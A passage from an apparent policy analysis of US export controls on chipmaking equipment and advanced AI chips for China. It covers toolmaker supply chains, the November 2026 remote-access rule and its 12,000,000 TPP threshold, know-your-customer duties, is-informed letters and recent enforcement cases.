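This gives Chinese toolmakers a reason to design machines around standard parts. If an American company adapts an unlisted power supply to fit a Chinese etching machine, the adapted version may become a listed component, so the toolmaker may do better to buy the standard version and make the changes itself. It can also buy unlisted sensors, cables and fittings separately instead of ordering a complete assembly that the supplier would have to classify as specially designed.

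These options are less useful to toolmakers on the Entity List. BIS added several in December 2024, including Naura, one of the largest in China. Their listings generally require a licence even for EAR99 parts.

### A sale to a toolmaker in China

Suppose an American company receives an order for high-vacuum valves from a Chinese toolmaker that is not on the Entity List. The valves fall within 2B999 and could normally go to China without a licence. The buyer says it will fit them to an ordinary etching machine, which falls within 3B991.

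The supplier needs a licence because the valves are on the Commerce Control List and it knows that they will help to produce listed equipment in China. BIS will normally presume denial, unless the exception for equivalent foreign-made goods applies. The licence requirement applies even if the etching machine can make only 90-nanometre chips.

If the toolmaker instead wants the same valves for machines that coat spectacle lenses, paragraph (a)(4) does not apply. A supplier whose customer builds both kinds of machine therefore has to find out what each order is for. One commenter asked whether a signed statement from the customer would be enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security said such statements were good practice but not conclusive.

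### A sale through a third country

A rule that covered only direct shipments would be easy to avoid. A Chinese toolmaker could ask a supplier in Malaysia to buy American parts, assemble them into a larger unit and send that unit to China. The toolmaker could also build its machines in Malaysia.

The indirect provision, paragraph (a)(4)(ii), requires a licence for an item on the Commerce Control List, wherever it is going, if two conditions hold. First, the item, either in its original form or after being built into another product, must be for developing or producing a foreign-made item in the entries above. Second, the company doing the development or production, or its ultimate parent, must be headquartered in a restricted country.

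BIS had already interpreted the October 2023 rule to cover some sales through third countries, and it made this explicit in the wording in April 2024. BIS's press release *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC’s Access* explained that parts intended for Chinese chipmaking equipment need a licence at the first export, even if another company will build them into something else before they reach the toolmaker. BIS simplified the provision in December 2024 after questions about how it applied to intermediate stages of production.

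For example, suppose an American company sells radio-frequency power supplies that fall within 3B991 to a Malaysian company that builds plasma sources. Plasma sources turn gas into the electrically charged mixture that some machines use for etching. If the American company knows that the plasma sources will go into etching machines that a Shanghai toolmaker is producing, it needs a licence to ship the power supplies to Malaysia, even if the finished plasma sources are not subject to the EAR.

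Paragraph (a)(4) does not apply if the Malaysian company supplies a Dutch toolmaker that builds its machines in the Netherlands, even if the toolmaker later sells a finished machine to a Chinese chip plant. Other controls may apply to that machine. Unlike the direct provision, which depends on where the American item goes, the indirect provision depends on who develops or produces the equipment.

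The difference matters most when companies operate abroad. If a Chinese toolmaker opens a factory in Malaysia, the indirect provision covers listed American parts for its machines. If a Dutch toolmaker opens a factory in Suzhou, the direct provision covers parts sent there. In that case BIS presumes approval, provided no company from a restricted country owns a majority of the toolmaker.

An American company also cannot take its parts outside the EAR simply by assembling them abroad. According to Payne and Sivakumar's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, Applied Materials argued that equipment it had assembled in another country was no longer of US origin under a customs-law test. BIS answered that this test does not apply to export controls and that the company had exported all the parts from the United States. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million to settle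 allegations over equipment exports linked to China. The case concerned the toolmaker's own machines, but the same point applies to an American company that sends parts to a foreign assembler.

### The temporary licence for foreign companies' supply chains

American, Japanese and European toolmakers have parts made in China too. An American toolmaker might send drawings and a listed sensor to a machine shop in Suzhou, which makes a chamber assembly and ships it to California. The work takes place in China and produces a listed component, so the direct provision applies even though no Chinese toolmaker will receive the assembly.

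BIS first dealt with such cases through one-year authorisation letters. In October 2023 it created a temporary general licence, which eligible companies could use without applying. The licence is in General Order No. 4, in a supplement to part 736 of the EAR. As published, it was limited to items that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. The recipient also had to be developing or producing parts or equipment at the direction of a company headquartered in the United States or in one of the two groups of friendly countries. The directing company could not be majority-owned by a company from a restricted country.

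The Suzhou machine shop could therefore receive an ordinary sensor for its American customer's work, but could not use it to make a part for a Chinese toolmaker. The Entity List and the controls on military users still applied. Companies had to keep their instructions to suppliers and a list of the suppliers that received them.

BIS wanted to give foreign toolmakers time to find suppliers outside the restricted countries or to apply for individual licences. The general licence was due to expire on 31 December 2025, but in December 2024 BIS extended the part for chipmaking equipment by a year and added some newly listed equipment, software and technology. A notice to exporters about customs filings, *REVISION BIS LICENSE TYPE C65* (2024), also gave 31 December 2026 as the final date for those items.

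The general licence nevertheless seems to have disappeared from the regulations well before then. In May 2026, CustomsMobile's *General Orders* already showed only the word "Reserved" in its place, as did the official text in BIS's *General Prohibitions* on 28 November. The October 2023 rule probably caused this, through an instruction that took effect on 1 January 2026. A note in an earlier BIS edition also gave that date as the end of several amendments to General Order No. 4. BIS apparently changed the expiry date in the text of the licence without cancelling the licence's scheduled removal.

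The removal may well have been a mistake, because General Order No. 6, which covers a different subject, still refers to a list of goods in the missing paragraph. Even so, an exporter would be unwise to rely on a permission that no longer appears in the regulations, and should assume that it needs an individual licence unless BIS has authorised the shipment in some other way.

That could be a serious problem for foreign toolmakers with Chinese contractors. BIS presumes approval when the end user is an American or allied company, but it might treat the Suzhou machine shop as the end user. The general licence avoided this question because eligibility depended on who directed the work.

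### Should the control depend on the type of chip?

Industry's main objection was that paragraph (a)(4) covers equipment for older chips. A supplier might be free to sell parts to a Chinese plant that makes 55-nanometre chips, but need a licence to sell the same parts to a company building machines for that plant. Commenters asked BIS to limit the control to equipment for advanced chips.

BIS refused, saying it wanted to stop Chinese companies from making front-end tools that could work at any node. It also wanted to hold back the wider Chinese equipment industry, which it thought would make the controls on advanced chips more effective over time. In the meantime, it invited companies to identify machines in 3B991 that only older plants use.

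There is a good technical argument for BIS's position. Allowing unrestricted supplies for basic equipment would help Chinese toolmakers develop the skills they need for better equipment. A company that builds a reliable vacuum system or wafer robot for older plants can use much of the same knowledge in a more advanced machine. Sales to older plants also pay for research and give engineers experience of running machines day after day.

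The argument is weaker for parts that Chinese toolmakers can easily buy from Japan or Europe, because the American company loses a customer without delaying the Chinese toolmaker much. Commenters also warned that foreign manufacturers would redesign their products to avoid American parts and the accompanying licence requirements. BIS tried to reduce that risk by exempting EAR99 goods and reviewing some applications case by case, but the remaining requirement still gives buyers a reason to prefer suppliers it doesn't cover.

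### Proposals to control more components

Since 2025, most pressure in Washington has been for a broader control. In testimony that year, McGuire called for comprehensive restrictions on Chinese toolmakers. In October 2025 the House committee on competition with China recommended tighter controls on components that Chinese companies could use to build their own machines.

To put these ideas into practice, BIS could, for example, restore the 2022 version of the rule and require a licence for any item that helps to produce listed equipment. This would stop toolmakers from buying unlisted parts and assembling them in China, but suppliers of cheap standard parts would have to find out which of their many customers make chipmaking equipment. They would also need licences for parts that a Chinese company could often replace within days.

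A country-wide requirement for selected components would be easier to follow. If BIS added a particular radio-frequency generator or precision valve to a stricter entry, suppliers would need a licence to send it to any buyer in China and would no longer have to find out whether it was for a toolmaker. It would be hard to choose components that few companies can make and that have few other uses. A strict control on general-purpose pumps would also affect drug makers and food factories.

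Adding more toolmakers to the Entity List would avoid both of those problems, but such lists soon go out of date. None of these measures would do much to restrict components that foreign suppliers can sell without a US licence. Chinese toolmakers are already replacing some imported parts, and a wider ban would give Chinese component makers more customers. BIS would therefore gain most from controlling parts that are hard to copy and available only from companies in a few cooperating countries.

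Paragraph (a)(4) already covers listed goods that a Chinese company uses to make components for chipmaking equipment. Neither of BIS's 2026 chip rules dealt mainly with toolmakers' supplies, so the proposed broader controls on components still depend largely on future rules or legislation such as the MATCH Act.

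## Chips for companies headquartered in restricted countries, wherever they operate

The licence requirement in paragraph (a)(3) of section 744.23 depends on where the buyer, or the buyer's ultimate parent company, has its headquarters. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid it by ordering advanced AI chips for a subsidiary in Frankfurt instead of for delivery to Beijing. The paragraph also covers the technology for producing advanced chips that such companies design. It does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that somebody else owns, which is the main reason BIS added section 744.24 in November 2026.

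Headquarters are a better test than place of registration. The parent companies of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are registered in the Cayman Islands but run their businesses from China. An order from a German subsidiary of any of them therefore counts as an order for a Chinese company. A company with its head office in Singapore and some Chinese shareholders generally falls outside the test, which gives Chinese start-ups a reason to move their head offices abroad.

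Advanced AI chips have their own entry on the Commerce Control List, 3A090. Paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful chips, generally those with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. Less powerful chips are in 3A090.b, and high-bandwidth memory is in 3A090.c. Servers and other products that contain the chips are listed in the ".z" paragraphs of other entries.

For processors, the headquarters test matters in countries such as Germany and Japan, where most buyers need no licence. In the United Arab Emirates and many other countries, every buyer needs one, so the location of its headquarters makes no difference. For high-bandwidth memory, the test applies everywhere outside the restricted countries.

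### Did the May 2026 guidance close a gap?

When the AI Diffusion Rule moved the most powerful chips into its worldwide licensing scheme, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed them from paragraph (a)(3). BIS's consolidated text of that paragraph therefore lists only the less powerful chips and high-bandwidth memory. After BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme, a supplier still clearly needed a licence to send a weaker chip to Alibaba's German subsidiary, but could argue that it no longer needed one for a stronger chip.

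BIS rejected that argument in its guidance of 31 May 2026. China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls and disrupting the chip supply chain. But trade lawyers thought the guidance clarified an existing rule and did not create a new one, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

The lawyers seem to be right about the law. The worldwide requirement stayed in the regulations until November 2026, whatever BIS had promised about enforcement, and guidance cannot create a licence requirement on its own. But a supplier that believed the 2025 announcement had some reason to think BIS would not object, so there was arguably a gap in enforcement for a year.

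The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS formally rescinded in November 2026, would have sorted countries into tiers, with few limits for close allies and caps on chips for most others. It would also have controlled the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). According to Morrison Foerster, BIS deleted several licence exceptions and the control entry for model weights, but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception for advanced computing manufacturing.

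The rescission probably also restored the most powerful chips to paragraph (a)(3) of section 744.23. The AI Diffusion Rule had removed them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the rescission as covering the worldwide requirement and the "other regulatory changes" that rule made. However, BIS did not mention the restoration in its summary of the rescission rule, and Morrison Foerster describes the rescission as covering most of the AI Diffusion Rule, so an exporter should check the amended wording. Either way, BIS states in the rescission rule that advanced chips for companies headquartered in restricted countries need a licence.

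### Chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad

Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs an AI processor and sends a Taiwanese plant a file describing every layer of the chip so that the plant can make it. Even though the file is the company's own work, a foreign direct product rule can make it subject to the EAR if the company used American design software to create it. Sending the file to Taiwan is then a reexport from China, and paragraph (a)(3)(ii) requires a US licence if the processor belongs in 3A090.a or 3A090.b.

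The Shenzhen company is unlikely to apply for a US licence to email its own design. The Taiwanese plant has more reason to care, because it depends on American machines and could be penalised for using a file sent from China without the required licence. As written, the provision also covers designs sent from Shenzhen to a plant in Shanghai, but BIS has little means of enforcing that.

A dishonest designer can try to hide a chip's purpose or recipient. In October 2024 TechInsights found a chip made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

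Since January 2025, foreign chip plants have had to presume that an advanced logic chip made for an outside designer belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. Under the original rule, a plant could overcome the presumption in several ways:

- The designer was on BIS's approved list or met the conditions for an "authorised" designer.
- The plant packaged the chip itself, outside the restricted countries, and confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
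- A packaging company that BIS had approved confirmed the transistor count.

Transistor count is a reasonable way to filter chips by purpose. A high-end phone processor has roughly 20 billion transistors, while Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. A plant can also estimate the count from the design, without having to trust the customer's description.

The November 2026 rule narrowed the options for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, if they or their parent companies are based in places where advanced AI chips need a licence. BIS wanted more oversight of companies from those places that have chips made in third countries. Those places now include Singapore, so a low transistor count may no longer be enough for a Singaporean designer of ordinary phone chips, and its manufacturer may want it to get BIS's approval first.

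The presumption works only if BIS enforces it. In August 2026 a member of the House of Representatives called on the government to do so, as Tom's Hardware reported in *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

### Why renting chips was not an export

A customer in Beijing can send code and data over the internet to chips in Malaysia, run the calculations there, and download the results, which may be a finished AI model. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity in this way was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). As long as the chips had gone to Malaysia lawfully, a Chinese company could rent thousands of processors it was not allowed to buy.

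Renting computing power overseas became important to Chinese AI companies. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027 (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

Section 744.24 requires a licence for the chips if the person exporting, reexporting or transferring them knows that they will be used in a data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in restricted countries. Small-scale renting remains outside this requirement, and the section does not declare computing services to be exports. Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows BIS's earlier position but does not entirely overturn it.

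This legal form probably leaves out data centres in the United States. Nvidia exports nothing when it sells chips to a data centre in Virginia, and renting those chips to a Chinese company involves no reexport or transfer abroad. BIS describes the new restrictions as applying to overseas data centres. A Chinese company could therefore apparently rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering section 744.24, while a deal for the same computing power in Malaysia would need a licence. Older rules on support for weapons programmes and military intelligence would still apply in Virginia, where the US government can also inspect a site more easily.

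### The 12,000,000 TPP threshold

The new control covers the chips in 3A090.a and 3A090.b, computers and other products that contain them, and related software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The licence requirement applies when a data centre supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies headquartered in restricted countries.

Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 times 8). At that rating, 757 chips stay just below the 12,000,000 threshold and 758 exceed it. The newer B200 does about 4,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of about 36,000.

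| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

The H100s would draw roughly a megawatt, which is small for an AI data centre. The installation would need about twice as many H100s to meet the legal definition of a supercomputer. TPP also counts low-precision arithmetic, which that definition excludes.

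A Chinese company that stays below the threshold could still train a model that was impressive two years ago, but it would find it hard to keep up with companies that use tens of thousands of newer chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which does 8-bit arithmetic as fast as the H100. The same training would take 757 H100s about five months.

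TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year gets far more computing than one that rents 800 for a weekend, but only the second exceeds the 12,000,000 threshold. It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them combined. Wiley describes computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. If a data centre rents 400 H100s each to Alibaba and Tencent, neither customer reaches the threshold alone but together they exceed it, so a cautious operator would count them together.

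The threshold applies to the data centre rather than each shipment, so once a site exceeds it, even one more chip can need a licence. On a strict reading, that includes a chip intended for a Malaysian bank that uses the same site. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power that serves customers from restricted countries separate from the rest.

### Linked data centres

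An operator could try to stay below the threshold by spreading its Chinese customers across several sites. The rule therefore adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The sites need not be near each other, unlike the parts of a supercomputer.

Suppose an operator has three linked sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and each supplies 300 H100s to Chinese companies. Each site provides about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold, but the three together provide about 14.2 million, which exceeds it.

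A Chinese company could instead rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators, or 3,500 chips and about 55 million TPP in total. If the sites are not linked, none of the operators exceeds the threshold. The company could not easily train one large model this way, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly, but it could run five separate experiments or answer questions from users of a finished model. If the customer's own software made the five sites work together, they might count as linked, but each operator would have trouble discovering that.

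### When the customers change later

A data centre may have no Chinese customers when its chips arrive but sign up several the following year. Under section 744.24, that change of use can count as a transfer even if the chips don't move. If the data centre starts supplying more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from restricted countries, whoever makes the transfer, such as its owner or operator, needs a licence.

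According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original export. Building American chips into a foreign server does not avoid the requirement either, because the de minimis rule does not apply when someone in the supply chain knows about the prohibited use.

The original chip supplier has to consider who its customer's customers will be. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, reports that the rule presumes a supplier knows of a prohibited use if a foreign data centre will not or cannot disclose who owns it. This gives an honest operator a good reason to disclose its owners, but it helps less when the operator has been misled about its customers, for example by a reseller acting for a Chinese company.

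### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which decide what products an online shop displays or what videos a social network plays next. It said they did not pose the same national security threat as other uses. The exemption matters to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, whose overseas businesses depend on such systems.

The same chips can run a recommender and train a language model on the same day. Suppose ByteDance rents 1,000 H100s and uses 400 only for recommendations. If those 400 are exempt from the count, the remaining 600 stay below the threshold. If ByteDance then moves 200 of the 400 to training a language model, the count rises to 800 and the operator needs a licence. An operator that rents out whole servers often cannot see what its customers run on them, so it would have to rely on contracts, declarations and perhaps technical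 monitoring that customers may resist.

### Existing services and the 90-day period

Section 744.24 took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that were already supplying companies from restricted countries above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. As worded, the rule requires them to have the licence by then, not just to have applied, so they also depend on how fast BIS completes its case-by-case review. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate, conditional 30-day grace period.

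An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This unusual penalty for breaking a licence requirement may reflect a legal difficulty, since the chips arrived before the rule existed and continuing the same service for the same customers is not obviously a new transfer. BIS can still refuse the operator more chips, which would hurt most data centres that want to expand or replace their equipment.

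The rule also makes statements about whether some earlier deployments for Chinese customers were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls these statements significant but contestable. Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have an obvious interest in contesting the rule's statements.

### Two requirements in Southeast Asia

Data centres in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence for advanced chips because of where they are, even if they have no Chinese customers. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted from these countries. For example, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this location-based requirement if the exporter files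 monthly reports, but they are not exempt from section 744.24.

The examples below assume a shipment of H100s, and that nobody involved is on the Entity List.

| Recipient | Use | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| German subsidiary of a Chinese company | Its own work | Yes, because of its headquarters |
| German cloud company | 500 chips rented to a Chinese company | No |
| German cloud company | 1,000 chips rented to a Chinese company | Yes, under section 744.24 |
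| Malaysian cloud company | No Chinese customers | Yes, because of its location |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | No Chinese customers | No, if the exporter files reports |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | 1,000 chips rented to a Chinese company | Yes, under section 744.24 |

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five already listed. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions and new licence requirements. That threat is meant to deal with the most likely response to the rule, which is for operators with Chinese customers to move to a country not yet on the list.

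### Objections from industry

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next AI models. Alibaba warned that it could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. The Chinese government called the rule economic coercion. Chan also reports that Lau predicted all Chinese companies would come to rely on domestic chips in the longer run. Losing access to rented Nvidia chips should bring Chinese chipmakers more customers, but the delay Lau described suggests that domestic chips cannot yet fill the gap.

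Lenders reacted within days. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, counts four loans totalling $7.8 billion that face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, though nobody has reported a cancelled deal. The largest is a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites serve customers including ByteDance. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Citi and JPMorgan added terms on US chip export rules to that loan. A breach of those rules could allow the lenders to declare a default.

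Some banks now want to see an export licence before they release money for chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). The same article describes a private credit fund that stepped back from a $300 million loan for a Thai data centre expected to serve Tencent. Banks have no duty to enforce the EAR, but a data centre that cannot get chips, or has to drop its biggest customer, may not be able to repay them. The rule can therefore restrict projects that BIS might have licensed. S&P Global Ratings analysts expected operators and lenders to stay cautious even if the government reversed the rule.

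The rule has hurt some data-centre lending, but that is partly what the government wanted. The loans that ran into trouble were largely for data centres whose business was giving Chinese anchor customers the access that the rule restricts. Operators with mixed customers have a stronger complaint, because they have to plan long-term investments around a threshold whose details remain uncertain.

### Objections from those who want stricter rules

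Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Others doubt that the Commerce Department will enforce it. In a letter published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick*, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, told the Commerce Secretary that the United States could not keep its lead in AI if the responsible agency failed to enforce its own controls.

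Enforcement will be harder than for shipments. An inspector can count the chips in a Malaysian data centre, but finding out who is using them means examining contracts and network records, and a customer can change its use within minutes. The government could make enforcement much easier by banning all rentals to companies from restricted countries, or by lowering the threshold until only trivial use was unrestricted. Operators would still have to identify Chinese customers behind resellers, but would no longer need to add up TPP or separate recommenders from other software. They would, however, lose ordinary business customers who pose little risk.

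It is also somewhat unclear who will interpret the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan's publication that they had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. BIS's licensing officers will nevertheless have to decide what counts as a linked data centre or a recommender system. Companies can comment to BIS on the rule until 19 January 2027, about a month before the period for existing services ends.

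## How an exporter comes to know the end use, and letters that name a plant

Most of section 744.23 applies only if the exporter knows what the buyer will do with the goods. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, but a seal maker in Ohio must still judge how a plant in Shanghai will use its seals, though its staff may never have been inside. It relies on what the customer says, what others have published and what its own employees notice. When BIS has better information than the supplier, it can settle the question with a letter naming the plant.

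### What a supplier may believe and what it has to check

BIS sets out its expectations in its "know your customer" guidance, a supplement to part 732 of the EAR. If nothing about an order looks suspicious, the supplier can rely on what the customer tells it and has no general duty to verify it. For example, it can accept a signed statement that a plant makes only 55-nanometre chips. The statement should give the address of the building and the most advanced chip made there, because the rule applies building by building. Sellers of listed chipmaking equipment have to ask in any case, because the unknown-node rule requires a licence if they don't find out which node the plant makes.

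An exporter may not rely on the customer's word when there are warning signs, which BIS calls red flags. Many apply to all exports, such as a buyer who won't explain what a product is for, or a freight company named as the final destination. Another is a customer who turns down installation and training, which would be odd for an etching machine because it needs skilled engineers to set it up. The buyer may have its own experts, but it may also plan to put the machine somewhere it doesn't want the manufacturer's engineers to see.

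In December 2024 BIS added warning signs specific to the chip industry. They include an order for production equipment from a distributor that has no plant, a request to service a machine modified for more advanced work, and a new customer whose managers or process engineers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List.

Once a warning sign appears, the supplier has to resolve it before shipping. It can ask the customer for an explanation and compare the answer with the plant's website, job advertisements, tender documents and published analyses of its chips. The sale can go ahead if this settles the supplier's doubts. Otherwise, the supplier has to drop the order, apply to BIS for a licence or ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The guidance sets no standard for how much inquiry is enough, so careful companies keep a record of what they asked and why the answers satisfied them.

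BIS tells exporters not to "self-blind", for example by instructing sales staff to keep customers from mentioning the end use. Such a policy is no defence, and BIS usually treats it as a reason for a heavier penalty. BIS can also treat a company as knowing what any one employee knows. If a field engineer in Wuhan learns that a supposedly mature plant is running 14-nanometre wafers, the company may legally be treated as knowing it, even if the engineer never told the export office in California.

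Large toolmakers with staff inside their customers' plants therefore bear more responsibility than a company that sells gaskets through distributors. That is reasonable, because the toolmakers have far better evidence of the end use. But cheap, ordinary goods, which are the hardest to trace, come from the suppliers that know the least about how their products are used.

### Why site visits rarely settle the matter

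American officials sometimes visit foreign buyers to check that goods are where the exporter said they would be. In China they need the agreement of the Ministry of Commerce, which arranges the visits and sends its own officials along, so the plant has time to prepare. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022 to discourage delay, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts to move the company onto its Unverified List, which brings extra paperwork and the loss of licence exceptions. After another 60 days without a check, it starts to move the company onto the Entity List.

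The policy gives China a reason to allow visits, but it does not change what a visitor can see. An inspector can match a serial number to a machine but cannot tell by looking at it which chips it makes, because the patterns are far too small to see and many models work in both mature and advanced plants. Production records and the settings stored in the machines would be better evidence, but chipmakers guard them as trade secrets. The plant could also run only older products on the day of the visit, and by then it will have used up many of the gases and solvents it bought.

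So a visit is most useful for finding out whether a machine has gone missing. Finished chips are better evidence of the node, but only once they are on sale, and a company with several plants may not reveal which one made a given chip.

### Letters that name a customer or a plant

The trade calls BIS's notices under section 744.23(b) "is-informed" letters. They can name a customer or plant, and a company that receives one then needs a licence whatever it thinks of the evidence. BIS can also give the notice orally, but must follow up in writing within two working days.

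The great advantage of these letters is speed, because BIS does not have to draft a public rule. BIS can also act on intelligence that it would not want to publish. In 2022, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, letters restricted Nvidia's and AMD's sales of their best AI chips to China and three American toolmakers' shipments to advanced Chinese plants. BIS later turned both sets of restrictions into rules for everyone. Under the Trump administration it has used letters fairly often, but has not always followed them with a rule.

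BIS does not publish the letters, so other suppliers may not know that one exists, and outsiders cannot judge how good the evidence was. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor without one can keep selling to the same plant unless it already knows enough to need a licence under the general prohibition.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* quotes internal messages that show how one company viewed such a letter. In September 2020 BIS wrote to Applied Materials about sales to SMIC. Section 744.23 did not exist yet, so BIS used a similar power in section 744.21, on military end uses. The company applied for licences and waited. Four months later a manager warned that SMIC "has several of our competitors knocking on their door". The company estimated its annual sales of one type of machine to SMIC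 at $112 million to $150 million, and the cost of losing all of SMIC's business at more than $1 billion a year. It thought foreign competitors could quickly supply most of what SMIC bought from it.

BIS can reduce unfairness among American companies by writing to all likely suppliers at once, though it may not know who they all are. Letters cannot do much about foreign competitors whose products are outside the EAR. A letter is well suited to stopping a delivery due next week, but relying on it alone becomes harder to justify over time, because the customer and the recipients soon know about it anyway, and a public rule would treat all suppliers alike.

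### Hua Hong in 2026

On 16 March 2026 Reuters reported that Hua Hong Group, China's second-largest chipmaker, was preparing to make 7-nanometre chips. Until then SMIC had been the only Chinese company able to make them. According to Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), which carried the report, the group's contract chipmaking business, Huali Microelectronics, had begun development the year before at Fab 6 in Shanghai. Huawei was collaborating on the work, and SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed equipment maker, was supporting it. Huali planned capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

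The report relied on anonymous sources. Reuters could not establish how Huali had achieved the process, how many of its chips worked, or which major equipment suppliers were involved.

In the week of 20 April the Commerce Department sent letters to at least a handful of equipment companies. Reuters' sources believed Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were among them. The letters restricted tools and other materials for two Huali plants that US officials believed might make China's most sophisticated chips. Huali's website described one, Fab 6, as a 28- and 22-nanometre plant. The other, Fab 8a, did not appear on the website, and sources believed it was still under construction. Shares in the three toolmakers fell 3 to 6 percent when the news came out on 28 April.

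Without a letter, a supplier would have had trouble deciding what to do about Fab 6. Before 16 March, public information pointed to a plant above the 16/14-nanometre threshold. The Reuters report was a clear warning sign, but it did not prove that the plant produced advanced chips in the legal sense. It described only development work and a prototype for Biren, a Chinese AI chip designer, and these may not count as production. But a supplier shipping a machine in April would have had good reason to expect production within months. Recipients of the letter did not have to settle this question. Fab 8a would have been even harder to judge, because an outsider could find almost nothing about it.

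The letters remain unpublished, so it is not certain that BIS relied on section 744.23(b), though that provision best fits what officials reportedly believed. *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours stricter controls, noted that it was not publicly known whether other suppliers had received letters or whether the letters covered other Hua Hong plants. McGuire, who wants broader controls, told Reuters that the restrictions would work only if they also covered toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries.

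The leak probably had some of the effect of a public rule, because any supplier that read the coverage now had a reason to ask questions before sending goods to Fab 6, even if it had not received a letter. But a leak is a haphazard way to inform an industry, and it does nothing about goods outside the EAR. Reuters pointed out that Hua Hong might be able to replace the restricted tools with foreign or Chinese ones.

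The group has kept growing since. In September its publicly traded chipmaker, Hua Hong Semiconductor (called Hua Hong Grace by the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES), acquired about 97.5 percent of Huali, according to Chen (2026), in *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*. It had announced the purchase before the letters, along with plans to raise 7.56 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) for upgrades and research at Huali. Also in September, DIGITIMES reported a $4.17 billion expansion in Wuxi, with capacity for 55,000 wafers a month. *Hua Hong Grace eyes silicon photonics expansion* (Li, 2026) reported that the company then posted record revenue for the third quarter and a 147.1 percent rise in profit.

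None of this is good evidence about the effect of the letters, which were aimed at two plants. Hua Hong's established business is in older and specialised chips, and it could earn record profits from those while its 7-nanometre project is held up for lack of machines. It is still unclear whether Huali will reach its end-of-year target.

The suppliers' figures are no more conclusive. EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026) reports that Lam told investors in October that wider licence requirements had cut its revenue from China and might cut it further. But China's share of Lam's sales rose from 26 percent in the June quarter to 35 percent in the September quarter. Lam gave no separate figure for Hua Hong.

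### What BIS has managed to prove

Three recent enforcement cases involved chip technology for China, and none of them rested on section 744.23.

| Company | Goods and buyer | Legal basis | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence (July 2025) | Design software and hardware for a military university using another name, and for an associated organisation | Entity List | $140 million, including criminal penalties and forfeitures |
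| Exyte (January 2026) | 884 instruments and control devices for SMIC's Beijing company | Entity List | $1.5 million |
| Applied Materials (February 2026) | Ion implanters for SMIC and its subsidiaries | Entity List for 55 charges, a letter for one | $252.5 million |

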